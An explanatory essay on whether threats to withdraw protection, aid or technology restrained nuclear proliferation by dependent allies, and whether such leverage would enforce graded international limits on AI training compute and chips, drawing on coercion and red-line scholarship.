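# Binary and graded targets of leverage in nuclear and AI restraint

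## Threats that rest on dependence, and the argument about AI

Since the 1940s the United States has tried to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. Many of the countries it pressed relied on it for protection, money or nuclear technology, which it could threaten to take away. The question is whether such threats would also keep a country within limits on artificial intelligence, which a developer can exceed by a little or by a lot.

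A patron is a state that supplies protection, aid or goods, and a client is a state that depends on them. A dependence-based threat is a patron's threat to withdraw something the client relies on unless the client complies. To carry out this threat, unlike a threat of attack, the patron only has to stop doing something it already does. A cutoff is the complete withdrawal of that support. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists the tools Washington has used against the spread of nuclear weapons, ranging from alliances, arms transfers and civilian nuclear exports to sanctions, sabotage and threats of preventive war. The alliances, arms and exports give Washington something to withhold later, but they can also backfire, since a country that buys a reactor learns things that are useful for a bomb.

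### Making a bomb, and promising not to

A nuclear weapon works by splitting the atoms of a heavy metal in a very fast chain reaction. Designing the weapon is difficult, but obtaining the metal is usually more work. A state can either enrich uranium or make plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon designers generally want around 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Technicians then dissolve the used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Both technologies have civilian uses, so the existence of a plant does not show whether its owner intends to build weapons.

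The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to inspections of its nuclear material. In exchange, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel under inspection. A member can therefore become a threshold state, which has not built a weapon but could do so soon after deciding to.

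The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of what they do resembles an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. The inspectors count, weigh and sample it, leave cameras and seals behind, and look for anything missing. They measure against the "significant quantity", the amount of material from which they assume a state could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency can report a government to the United Nations Security Council, and it can suspend the technical aid it gives members. That aid is small compared with the protection, money and reactors that a patron like the United States can supply, so the stronger threats based on dependence come from patrons.

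### Threat and assurance

Coercion means changing what someone does by threatening a penalty. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that every case has three parts: a threatened punishment, a demand, and an assurance that complying will prevent the punishment. The assurance is often unspoken. Pauly borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which "stop or I'll shoot" makes sense only if it implies that stopping will prevent the shot.

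Iraq in the 1990s is a case where assurance failed. After the Gulf War, on Pauly's account, Iraq destroyed its programme for weapons of mass destruction and admitted inspectors, though it never told them everything. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. Pauly thinks the problem is general, because steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable. A government that writes sanctions into law shows that it is serious, but it then needs its legislature's help to lift them. In the counts Pauly collects, American threats of all kinds have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time.

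Pauly's four cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) concern states that were not allies of the country threatening them, and the book distinguishes coercive assurance from the promise to defend an ally. The two are hard to separate when the threatened penalty is the loss of protection, because the assurance "We will not abandon you if you comply" is worth only as much to a client as the patron's promise to defend it.

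A simple inequality shows where dependence comes in. Let *L* be what the patron's support is worth to the client, and *b* what the client would gain from a breach, meaning conduct beyond what the rule allows, whether or not anyone detects it. Let *s* be the chance that the patron withdraws its support after a breach, and *r* the chance that it withdraws the support even though the client complied. A client that weighs only these things will comply when

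*b* < (*s* − *r*) × *L*

The chance *s* equals *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability that the patron detects the breach and *q* is the probability that it then carries out the threat. Suppose the support is worth 100 to the client and a bomb is worth 20. The patron would detect a bomb programme nine times in ten and act on the discovery half the time, and a compliant client has a one-in-ten risk of losing the support anyway. The right-hand side is then (0.45 − 0.10) × 100 = 35, which is more than 20, so the client complies. If the risk of abandonment despite compliance rises to three in ten, the figure drops to 15 and the client builds the bomb, even though the patron's threat is as credible as before.

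A cutoff with no condition attached gives no leverage. Anderson and colleagues recount that soon after the Second World War, the United States moved to cut Britain off from the nuclear cooperation it had promised its wartime partner. The law Congress passed in 1946 did not offer to restore the cooperation in return for British restraint, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952.

The size of *L* depends partly on who else could supply the same thing. Anderson and colleagues point out that the United States must be strong relative to other great powers as well as to the country it is pressing, or that country will turn to one of them. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to promise not to enrich uranium in return for a nuclear cooperation agreement. Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors on easier terms, and the United States settled for a non-binding statement of intent. American firms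 had supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun worldwide since 2000, compared with 19 from Russia and China.

### Did the threats work?

Protection alone did not keep client states from considering nuclear weapons. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered them after 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of NATO's fourteen members at the time had done so, but only one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Most American allies still ended up without nuclear weapons, and scholars disagree about how much American threats contributed to that outcome.

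Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, credits threats with much of the success in restraining nuclear programmes, based on one case, West Germany from 1954 to 1969. A client in a dangerous neighbourhood can never be sure that its patron will still protect it in twenty years. It therefore wants both the patron's security guarantee and its own bomb, and no amount of reassurance will stop it wanting the bomb. To stop the client from building one, the patron has to threaten military abandonment and also promise to continue or increase its protection if the client gives up its nuclear programme. This works better the more the client depends on the patron for its defence.

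In *Article Review 50*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2016) thought that the case, built from archival documents and earlier histories, convincingly showed that Bonn wanted nuclear weapons and that American pressure and assurances together made it back away. West Germany is evidence against relying on reassurance alone. It had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons on its soil that its own soldiers could physically access, and it was still interested in a bomb. This interest was not unusual among American clients. Miller cites Gerzhoy's count that twelve of 27 explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The American threat to leave was also easier to believe then than it may seem in hindsight, because Washington had considered pulling out of Europe throughout the 1950s.

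Miller also saw two gaps in Gerzhoy's argument. First, Gerzhoy never makes clear how much assurance is enough. Troops and consultation are supposed to suffice, yet West Germany showed interest in nuclear weapons again when President Lyndon Johnson's administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear fleet. The second, more troublesome gap is that if a patron's threats are so effective, a client should expect them and never start seeking nuclear weapons. Miller suggested that West Germany may not have expected such harsh treatment because the United States had no reputation for enforcing nuclear restraint until the 1970s.

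Lanoszka doubts that threatening abandonment can stop a client from seeking the bomb if fear of abandonment is what drives it to seek one. In the inequality, the threat is meant to raise *s*, but a nervous client may take it as evidence of the patron's long-run intentions. That would raise *r* and *b* too, since a state that expects to be alone has more use for a bomb. Lanoszka adds that a patron cannot easily carry out such a threat, because ending a treaty alliance requires Congress and several government agencies to act, frightens other allies, and may tempt the adversary to attack.

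The book rests on archival studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with shorter ones of Britain, France, Norway, Australia and Taiwan. Lanoszka chose the three main cases because an American alliance was most likely to have inhibited interest in the bomb there, so evidence of weak influence in those cases carries more weight. In West Germany, the trouble began when President Eisenhower's administration began to rely less on troops and more on nuclear weapons, and American newspapers reported plans for large withdrawals. Soon afterwards, West Germany joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. The United States tried several remedies through the alliance and struggled to use its economic power to secure agreements. Lanoszka finds that domestic politics better explains West Germany's later decisions on the NPT, which it signed in 1969, weeks after a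 change of government, and ratified only in 1975. Japan relied on the United States for its civilian nuclear programme, but still made developing centrifuges a national priority after China had tested a bomb and the American position in Vietnam had begun to deteriorate. It ratified the treaty in 1976 because of domestic politics and because it had secured an acceptable inspection agreement.

Lanoszka argues that coercion played a smaller part than other scholars suppose, and that where it did work, it relied on the client's economic or technological dependence. A patron can threaten a client's trade, aid or currency or, better still, block the credit and technology that its nuclear industry needs. Such threats leave the military guarantee intact, so they do not add to the fear that drove the client towards nuclear weapons. South Korea is the main example, though even there violations of the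 inspection rules persisted into the early 1980s. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, re-examined the West German and South Korean cases and reached a view closer to Gerzhoy's. Korda concludes that guarantees and threats work only in combination, because relying on either alone encourages the client to hedge by developing its nuclear options in secret while it stays under the patron's protection.

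*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that leaders weigh the risk of American sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme. States that depend heavily on the United States for trade or security have the most to lose, so they don't start one if they believe the threat. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress had written sanctions into law and Washington had begun to impose them regularly. The states that went ahead after that were insulated, inward-looking regimes with little to lose, and sanctions against them mostly failed. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore understates the policy's success, because it leaves out the states that were deterred from starting. Miller tested this argument with statistics on countries across the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South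 Korea and Taiwan.

Miller (2018), in *Stopping the Bomb*, extends the work with case studies of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France. In a roundtable on the book by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Matthew Fuhrmann highlights that sanctions stopped three of 22 weapons programmes already under way, about 14 percent. He likens judging sanctions by that figure to judging traffic laws by the drivers who got tickets, which leaves out those who slowed down for fear of one. Imposed sanctions can still work if the dependent state misjudged the risk. Miller (2014), in the doctoral thesis behind the book, concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that a believable threat can halt a programme already in progress when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions.

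Deterrence is hard to prove because the evidence for it is that nothing happened. Miller measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops, and finds that dependent states became less likely to pursue a bomb after 1976. But other things changed in the same decade. Fuhrmann notes that the NPT came into force in 1970, so Miller's variable for the years after 1976 may be picking up some of the treaty's effect, even though his models control for whether each state had ratified it. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that began restricting sensitive sales in the mid-1970s. Andrew Coe thinks the book neglects the Soviet Union, which cooperated with Washington to keep the bomb from both sides' friends. That cooperation would have directly increased dependence, since a client relies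 more on its patron when the rival superpower won't help it either. Lanoszka adds that Washington pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have learned much from it.

Still, the three accounts are more compatible than the tone of the dispute suggests. Lanoszka also concludes that it is easier to deter a client from starting than to make it stop, which is close to Miller's main result. All three treat dependence as the source of leverage, though Gerzhoy means military dependence, Lanoszka economic and technological dependence, and Miller any of these. The studies also measure success differently, so the same client can count as a success by one standard and a failure by another. Miller asks whether a state pursued nuclear weapons. Lanoszka counts any attempt to acquire enrichment or reprocessing without proper safeguards or international agreements, so his measure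 includes efforts by Japan, Italy and West Germany that the usual data sets omit. Pauly, writing about states that were not allies, counts even a partial concession as a success.

### The argument about AI

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. Compute is the processing work used to train or run such a system. Engineers usually count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication, and the largest training runs use well over 10²⁵ of them. Governments that wanted to restrain AI could set a limit, the point on a scale at which compliance ends, on compute, capability or use. They could cap the FLOP in a training run or the number of chips in a cluster, forbid systems that perform too well at a dangerous task such as helping to design a pathogen, or allow a system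 to exist but restrict what people do with it or how freely it acts on its own. A patron could most obviously withhold advanced chips, because few companies can design or make them and most countries must import them.

The case for expecting less from dependence here than in the nuclear field has five premises.

1. In the nuclear case the patron demanded one outcome: no bomb.
2. The patron could see a breach of that demand.
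3. Limits on AI would concern quantities that vary by degree.
4. Breaches of those limits are harder to detect.
5. A threat to withdraw support loses force when breaches are small or hard to see.

So dependence gives a patron less leverage over AI than it gave over the bomb.

Premise 1 describes a binary target, a demand that the client either meets or does not, where partial compliance does not matter to the patron. The premise is true only if Washington cared about the bomb and little short of it. Washington could have tolerated a reprocessing plant, or treated the plant as the first piece of a bomb and therefore as a breach, and the premise would still hold. It would be false if Washington kept negotiating over how much plant, material and testing it would allow a client.

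Premise 2 requires the patron to learn of the breach while withdrawal could still change the outcome. The whole world can detect a nuclear test, but by then the client has its bomb and a cutoff can only punish. The patron also needs evidence solid enough to justify damaging a relationship that it, too, values.

Premise 3 makes the target a graded one, a limit on some quantity that the client can exceed by a little or by a lot. Being able to count FLOP is not enough to support the premise, because kilograms of plutonium can be counted too and a patron can still demand none. The premise requires that there be no comparable "none" that a patron could plausibly demand for AI. It also requires that the size of the violation matter, so that a training run 5 percent over the limit harms the patron less than one ten times over.

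Premise 4 is a separate claim from premise 3 and needs its own evidence. A car's speed is a matter of degree, yet it can be measured easily with a radar gun, while whether the driver has a pistol in the glove compartment is a yes-or-no matter that no passer-by can settle. Supporting the premise requires comparing what an inspector or an intelligence service could learn about data centres, chips and software with what their counterparts could learn about a nuclear programme with similar effort.

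Premise 5 joins two claims, and the one about breaches that are hard to see follows fairly directly from the inequality. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of detection from nine in ten to five in ten lowers the right-hand side from 35 to 15, below the 20 the client stands to gain. Poor detection can also weaken the threat if it leads the patron to punish clients that complied, because that raises *r*.

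The claim about small breaches requires further assumptions. A cutoff also hurts the patron, perhaps by losing it an ally or an export market, so the patron may be unwilling to impose one over a minor violation, which lowers *q*. But the client also gains very little from a minor violation, which lowers *b*. The threat weakens only if *q* falls faster than *b*, or if the client can accumulate small breaches until they amount to a large one. In either case, the patron must also lack a smaller penalty to match the smaller offence.

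Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion compares the two fields only at equal levels of dependence. *L* multiplies everything else on its side of the inequality. A client with no other source of chips might give in to a threat that its patron is only half as likely to carry out, while a client with a second supplier would take the risk.

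## What makes a target binary or graded

Premise 1 calls the nuclear demand binary, and premise 3 calls limits on AI graded. The word "binary" runs together the answers to four questions:

- Does the quantity come in steps, or can it take any value?
- Is the rule sharp or vague?
- Does the harm jump at the limit, or does it rise smoothly?
- Is a breach easy to observe?

A speed limit is binary in some ways and graded in others. A car's speed can take any value, but the rule is binary, since 31 miles an hour breaks a limit of 30. The harm rises gradually, because a pedestrian hit at 31 is only slightly more likely to die than one hit at 30. Speed is easy to measure but the readings are slightly inaccurate, so British police guidance suggests that officers start issuing penalties at 35 in a 30 zone. A driver who knows this may treat 34 as the real limit.

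Other combinations are just as common. "Dangerous driving" is an offence with a vague rule. The weight on a bridge can take any value, but the harm jumps when the bridge collapses. Warheads come in whole numbers, but adding one more to forty hardly makes a country more dangerous.

A target is binary, as defined earlier, if partial compliance does not matter to the patron, so the question about harm decides which targets are binary. A limit on training compute would be binary if systems above some size could do a dangerous thing that smaller ones could not do at all. The answers to the other three questions still affect how well a threat works. In the inequality, a breach that is hard to observe lowers *p*, the chance of detection. A vague rule raises *r*, the chance that a client loses its support despite complying, because patron and client may disagree about what complying means. If the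 quantity comes in steps, the client cannot try a tiny breach.

Nuclear physics does have a threshold. A chain reaction in uranium-235 or plutonium grows only above a certain mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece. But that mass depends on the metal's density, what surrounds it and the designer's skill, so a government setting a limit can't simply look it up. The 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that inspectors use as their benchmark is a round number that governments agreed on, and a capable designer could build a bomb with less.

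### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

A limit can hold even where crossing it causes no sudden increase in harm. Thomas Schelling's explanation starts from a puzzle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than 11.40 for meeting a friend, but each person can expect the other to think of it.

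Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), from which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long extracts, applies the idea to war. The European enemies of the Second World War did not use gas against each other in battle. They had signed a protocol against it in 1925, but Schelling thought the protocol could not explain their restraint by itself, since only the fear of a reply in kind enforced it. Other rules were conceivable, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only for the defending side, and some might have been fairer. But enemies who cannot negotiate must guess which rule the other side has in mind. "No gas" is the easiest to guess, because any version of "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and when. If they guess wrong at first, they may lose the chance of any limit at all.

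A ban on any use of nuclear weapons is the easiest limit to keep. Schelling asked why an army that may use ten nuclear weapons should not use eleven, or a hundred. Once the army has used one on a uniquely valuable bridge, its commanders will find a second target almost as valuable, and then a third.

A salient line is a limit that stands out from its neighbours for a reason both sides recognise. "None" is one example. A line can also be geographic, such as the Yalu River between North Korea and China, which the United States did not bomb across in the Korean War. Lines of latitude can work too, because they are on everyone's map. Other lines can come from established conventions. Nuclear inspectors call uranium highly enriched from 20 percent upwards, and diplomats treat that number as a boundary, although uranium enriched to 19 percent is little different from uranium enriched to 21 percent.

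Schelling's nuclear example also shows that a limit's salience need not depend on the harm a weapon does. The smallest nuclear bombs are no more powerful than a very large load of ordinary explosive, and nobody would expect armies to observe a one-ton limit on ordinary bombs. People still treat nuclear weapons as different, partly because governments have gone so long without using them. Schelling thought that if the United States had wanted to stay free to use them later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without a military need, to prevent a precedent of non-use. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) noted that one appendix assumed nobody had used an atomic weapon since Nagasaki, and hoped this would remain true through many more printings.

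President Obama's 2012 warning against the use of chemical weapons in Syria drew the same kind of line. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013) called the distinction between chemical and conventional weapons arbitrary and morally questionable in a war that had reportedly killed more than 70,000 people. That is a fair criticism about the harm each kind of weapon caused, but everyone could still tell a chemical attack from an artillery attack.

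Shared belief has limits, though. Some strategists held that a war would become unlimited as soon as American and Soviet infantry started shooting at each other. Schelling found it hard to see how even a strong belief in this could have made it true.

Schelling's argument applies differently to a patron and its client, because he was mostly concerned with enemies who bargain through their actions. He granted that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Patrons and clients usually have both, so they can settle on 300 kilograms or 5,000 machines without guessing. Salience matters more to them in keeping the agreement than in reaching it. If the client exceeds a limit of 5,000 machines by fifty, the patron's officials still have to persuade one another that the excess is worth breaking with the client over.

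### Four weaknesses of a red line

A patron draws a red line when it says that crossing a certain limit will bring a penalty. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) describes crises as contests in which one side draws such lines and the other looks for ways to gain something without openly crossing them. The challenger often uses a fait accompli, taking what it wants and leaving its opponent to accept the loss or escalate. Altman identifies four weaknesses in red lines that make this possible, each allowing a different evasion. He later applied them to nuclear programmes with Nicholas Miller, whose work on sanctions appeared above.

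- An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from the alternatives on either side. The client can exceed it by a little, and then by a little more.
- An imprecise line leaves it unclear which acts would cross it. The client can do something doubtful and insist that it complied.
- An unverifiable line is one the client can cross without the patron finding out, or without leaving enough proof to act on. The client can cheat in secret.
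- An incomplete line leaves another route to the thing the patron wants to prevent. The client can take that route without breaking the rule.

All four come in degrees. Inspectors can check an enrichment limit quite well at a plant full of cameras, but much less well in a country that may have a second, hidden plant. Whether a limit is precise is also separate from whether anyone has stated it. A president can announce a vague demand on television, and two governments can both understand an exact limit that neither has stated.

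Imprecision and unverifiability match the earlier questions about vague rules and hidden breaches. Arbitrariness is a lack of salience, and Schelling's examples show that salience can exist with or without a jump in harm. Incompleteness matches none of the four questions, and the inequality leaves it out too, so a client could satisfy the inequality and obey the patron's rule for years while moving steadily closer to a bomb.

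Altman tested the theory on the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and a new data set of every land grab since 1918. States gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by threatening another state into handing it over. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of unclear border, even though most of the world's territory is neither. However, this evidence is about soldiers taking land. A client needs years to build an enrichment plant, which gives its patron time to notice and tighten the rule.

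The table applies the scheme to four lines that a patron might draw around a nuclear programme. The figure of 5,000 centrifuges is roughly the number the 2015 agreement allowed Iran to operate (Lebovic 2016, *Red Lines and Green Lights*).

| Line | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear test | No | Slightly: a state may call its test peaceful | Only for very small explosions | Yes: it permits bomb material and untested bombs |
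| No assembled weapon | No | Yes: a state can store the parts separately | Yes | Yes: it permits everything up to the last step |
| No uranium at 90 percent | Mostly | No | At hidden plants | Yes: it permits large stocks at 60 percent, and plutonium |
| No more than 5,000 centrifuges | Yes | Only if the rule does not name the model | At hidden plants | Yes: it permits better machines, unless the rule bans them, and plutonium |

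Weapon designers prefer uranium enriched to 90 percent, but that level is not a natural boundary, because a bomb works below it. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged about 80 percent. Most of the enrichment work comes early, because it mainly consists of removing the other isotope, uranium-238, and there is most of it to remove at the start. By the standard formula for enrichment work, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste, a plant has done about 71 percent of the work of reaching 90 percent when it reaches 5 percent, about nine-tenths at 20 percent, and about 98 percent at 60 percent. The amount of material matters as well as the percentage. Lebovic notes that enlarging a stock of 20 percent uranium is no more of a threat than adding centrifuges that make low-enriched uranium, since those could eventually supply a large arsenal.

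A red line drawn at an assembled weapon is easy to recognise but very hard to police. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller (2021) estimated that Iran was then probably about a month from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and another year or two from a weapon that a missile could carry. Inspectors tracked the uranium but not the later work, which would therefore be harder to detect and stop.

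The centrifuge limit is the least salient, since nobody can say why 5,000 is safe and 5,100 is not. Its drafters compensated by adding other limits, which Lebovic lists. Iran could run only an older, less efficient model at one site, enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the product. It also had to give up reprocessing. Each number is arbitrary, but together they block routes that any one of them would leave open. A single line at "none" is easier to defend, but a set of numbers can cover more of what the patron fears. In the 1980s, by contrast, Washington gave Pakistan only one number, 5 percent enrichment.

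### A test as the line

Of the four lines, a ban on testing best fits what people mean when they call the nuclear demand binary. A country has either tested or it hasn't, and seismometers around the world record any sizeable underground explosion. Lebovic sets out the argument for drawing the line at testing, much of it from the political scientist Jacques Hymans. Nearly every nuclear power has announced its status with a test. A test can fail, as some of North Korea's did, so having the material does not prove that a state has a working bomb. Japan holds a large stock of bomb-usable material without having decided to build a bomb. A patron that treats a country as guilty at an earlier stage gives it less reason to stop there.

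Israel is the obvious counterexample, since it acquired an arsenal without an acknowledged test. Hymans and Gratias compared two lines drawn against Iran, Obama's "no weapon" and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's "no weapons capability." They argued that Netanyahu's version treats a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as practically equivalent to a bomb. In their view, today's candidates for the bomb have neither the will nor the ability to copy Israel, so a test is almost inevitable. Lebovic finds this persuasive for Iran, which repeatedly tested its missiles and would want the world to know about a bomb it meant as a deterrent.

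The argument resolves the worry about an arsenal that is never tested, but not a problem of timing. A government could enrich enough uranium for several bombs, scatter and hide it, build a few crude devices and only then test one. Lebovic calls this the most compelling objection to the testing standard. An attacker that waited for the test would face many small hiding places instead of a handful of large, vulnerable plants, with some doubt about whether any of them held a finished weapon, and a cutoff would also come too late.

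Moving the line earlier solves this, but crossing it then proves less. In 2012 Netanyahu put the line at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. That would have left Iran further from a weapon, but the amount of material is a matter of degree, and some states without nuclear weapons already have plenty. Some American critics wanted an even earlier line, with a refusal to cooperate with inspectors treated as the breach. That would give the most warning but the weakest proof, since governments refuse inspectors for many reasons.

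### Clear and vague lines

A patron that has chosen its line may hesitate to tell the client exactly where it is. Lebovic gives the main reason, that a client who knows the limit can "snuggle up" to it. If the ceiling is 5,000 centrifuges, the client knows that 4,999 are safe. A precise public line can also force the government that drew it to act over something trivial, mainly to protect its reputation for acting. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, add that an adversary can ignore the line, leaving Washington to decide how to respond. They still advise against giving up red lines altogether.

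Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, took the other side in the argument over Iran, saying that red lines help diplomacy and prevent conflict. Singh observed that Iran's government had advanced carefully, despite its bluster. Careful governments are the most likely to stop at a clear line, but also to go right up to it.

If the line is vague, a client that wants more will test it. Brewer and Miller quote an American envoy's warning in 2021 that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". An Iranian official could not have learned from this whether enriching to 60 percent was already too close, and the easiest way to find out was to continue. Altman's grey areas have the same effect.

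Vagueness also weakens the patron's leverage over clients that mean to comply. In the earlier example, the client valued the patron's support at 100 and the bomb at 20, with *s* at 0.45 and *r* at 0.10. Suppose vague wording creates a 40 percent chance that the patron would count the client's permitted work as a breach. If the patron punished these supposed breaches as often as real ones, that would add 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 to *r*. The right-hand side would drop from 35 to 17, below the value of the bomb, so the client would no longer have reason to comply.

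The patron can be clear about its demand and still keep the penalty vague. The client then knows what to avoid, while the patron stays free to choose a response that suits the offence. Obama's warning to Syria was vague about both. Lebovic points out that Obama never specified how much gas, how certain the evidence or how direct the government's involvement would have to be, or what the United States would do and when. When the administration conceded that Syria might have used chemical weapons but did not respond forcefully, critics said that American credibility had suffered, even though the warning had been vague.

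Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev's data on sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000 provide some broader evidence for clear demands. In these data, 74 percent of threats were specific about the demand and 47 percent were specific about the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often than those without. The comparison is suggestive at best, because governments may find it easier to be specific when they are asking for something small. But sanctions are closer than air strikes to threats based on dependence, so this evidence bears more directly on patrons and clients than the dispute over bombing Iran does.

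Gould-Davies raises a more radical objection, that fixed lines do not exist. Writing about Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, he argues that Russia has only a range of options at each moment, with risks and benefits that its opponents can influence. The Soviet position in the Cuban Missile Crisis changed within days. This is a useful warning against treating a declared line as a tripwire, and it fits many threats by patrons. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarks that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had stayed up all night checking whether it was worth it. Declaring war over Poland, by contrast, was a policy that Britain had to choose. Cutting off a client is much more like the decision over Poland. A patron cannot settle that choice in advance by stating a line, but stating one can make backing down more embarrassing,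 which raises *q*, the chance that the patron carries out its threat.

### What the numbers leave out

Lebovic's more basic criticism, which applies to both clear and vague lines, is that governments argue about centrifuges and kilograms when they really disagree about what the other country intends. People who doubt that Iran has much use for a bomb prefer distant or vague lines, while people who expect it to use one for aggression want the line close. Technical debate cannot settle this disagreement because both camps can accept the same figures.

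Lebovic's best evidence comes from the Cold War. American hawks and doves fought for decades over missile numbers, payloads and treaty loopholes. Their quarrel faded after the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in 1987 and agreed in 1991 to cut its land-based missiles. These steps persuaded both camps that it was not planning an attack, although Lebovic notes that the structure of its nuclear force had not significantly changed. Similarly, Japan and South Korea had more developed nuclear industries than Iran but caused far less alarm.

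Intentions are a poor basis for a rule, however. A client can let inspectors count its centrifuges, but it has no comparable way to show them its plans for the next decade, and those plans may change with the next government. Outsiders also misread intentions. Lebovic's own example is the 2002 American intelligence estimate, which wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Even the Soviet reversal worked partly through measurable acts, since accepting inspectors and scrapping missiles convinced the hawks.

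Lebovic's point changes what it means to call a target binary, because the same demand can be binary for one client and graded for another. Whether partial compliance matters depends on how much harm the patron expects from it, which depends on the client as well as the technology. Washington could regard an enrichment plant in one country as a modest risk to manage and an identical plant in another as the first step toward a bomb.

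## Whether "no bomb" was a single, visible outcome

American presidents have disagreed about how much nuclear technology other countries should have, but they have usually stated the basic demand as no nuclear weapons. Premise 1 relies on a literal reading of that demand, and there are good reasons for one. A country either has a bomb or lacks one. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state by an event, as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other members' promise contains no quantity to argue about.

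*Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013), the defence of Obama's "no weapon" line discussed above, treats the first test as the decisive moment. Of the ten states Hymans and Gratias count as having acquired nuclear weapons, they think only Israel almost certainly put bombs into service without testing one. Judging a country by its stock of fissile material has misled Washington. The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations both believed that North Korea had built one or two weapons in the early 1990s, because they thought it had enough plutonium, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled.

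This argument is stronger for plutonium than for uranium. The makers of the Hiroshima bomb did not test its simple uranium design because they were confident it would work. A country with enough highly enriched uranium could copy that approach, so its neighbours would be unwise to wait for a test before becoming concerned.

### The approach to a bomb

The main objection to premise 1 is that a country can get most of the way to a bomb without having one. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They place this status on a scale that runs from ordinary technical ability to warheads on missiles.

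| Stage | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical ability, with no plan for weapons | More than two years |
| Hedging | A weapons option it created on purpose and could reverse | More than six months |
| Threshold | A programme for bomb material, basic weapon design and means of delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate parts for a crude first weapon | Weeks |
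| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

A state needs five things to move down this table: bomb material, a working weapon design, a missile or aircraft to carry it, armed forces trained to handle it, and a strategy for keeping the option open. It can be far ahead on one and behind on another. In 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear organisation, compared his country's position to having made a car's engine and gearbox separately.

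Outsiders usually estimate how close a country is to a bomb from the first of the five items, bomb material. Levite and Dalton explain that this material is the hardest part to do without and the easiest to count. It is also the only part that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a mandate to check, and no international body has a standing mandate to look for warhead design work.

Their definition also includes intent. Japan could probably build a bomb within months, but there is little public evidence that it plans to, so it is closer to latency than to the threshold.

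The treaty does not clearly allow or rule out this approach. It forbids members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not say when manufacture begins, as its negotiators knew. According to Levite and Dalton, many governments would give up the bomb only if they could keep the means to build one in an emergency, including the right to leave the treaty at three months' notice. They conclude that a ban on threshold status would be politically, legally and technically infeasible, and propose stricter transparency requirements for threshold states instead.

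### How much material counts as a bomb

People who want a threshold earlier than a nuclear test usually use the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading too much into it. The amount allows for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's figure.

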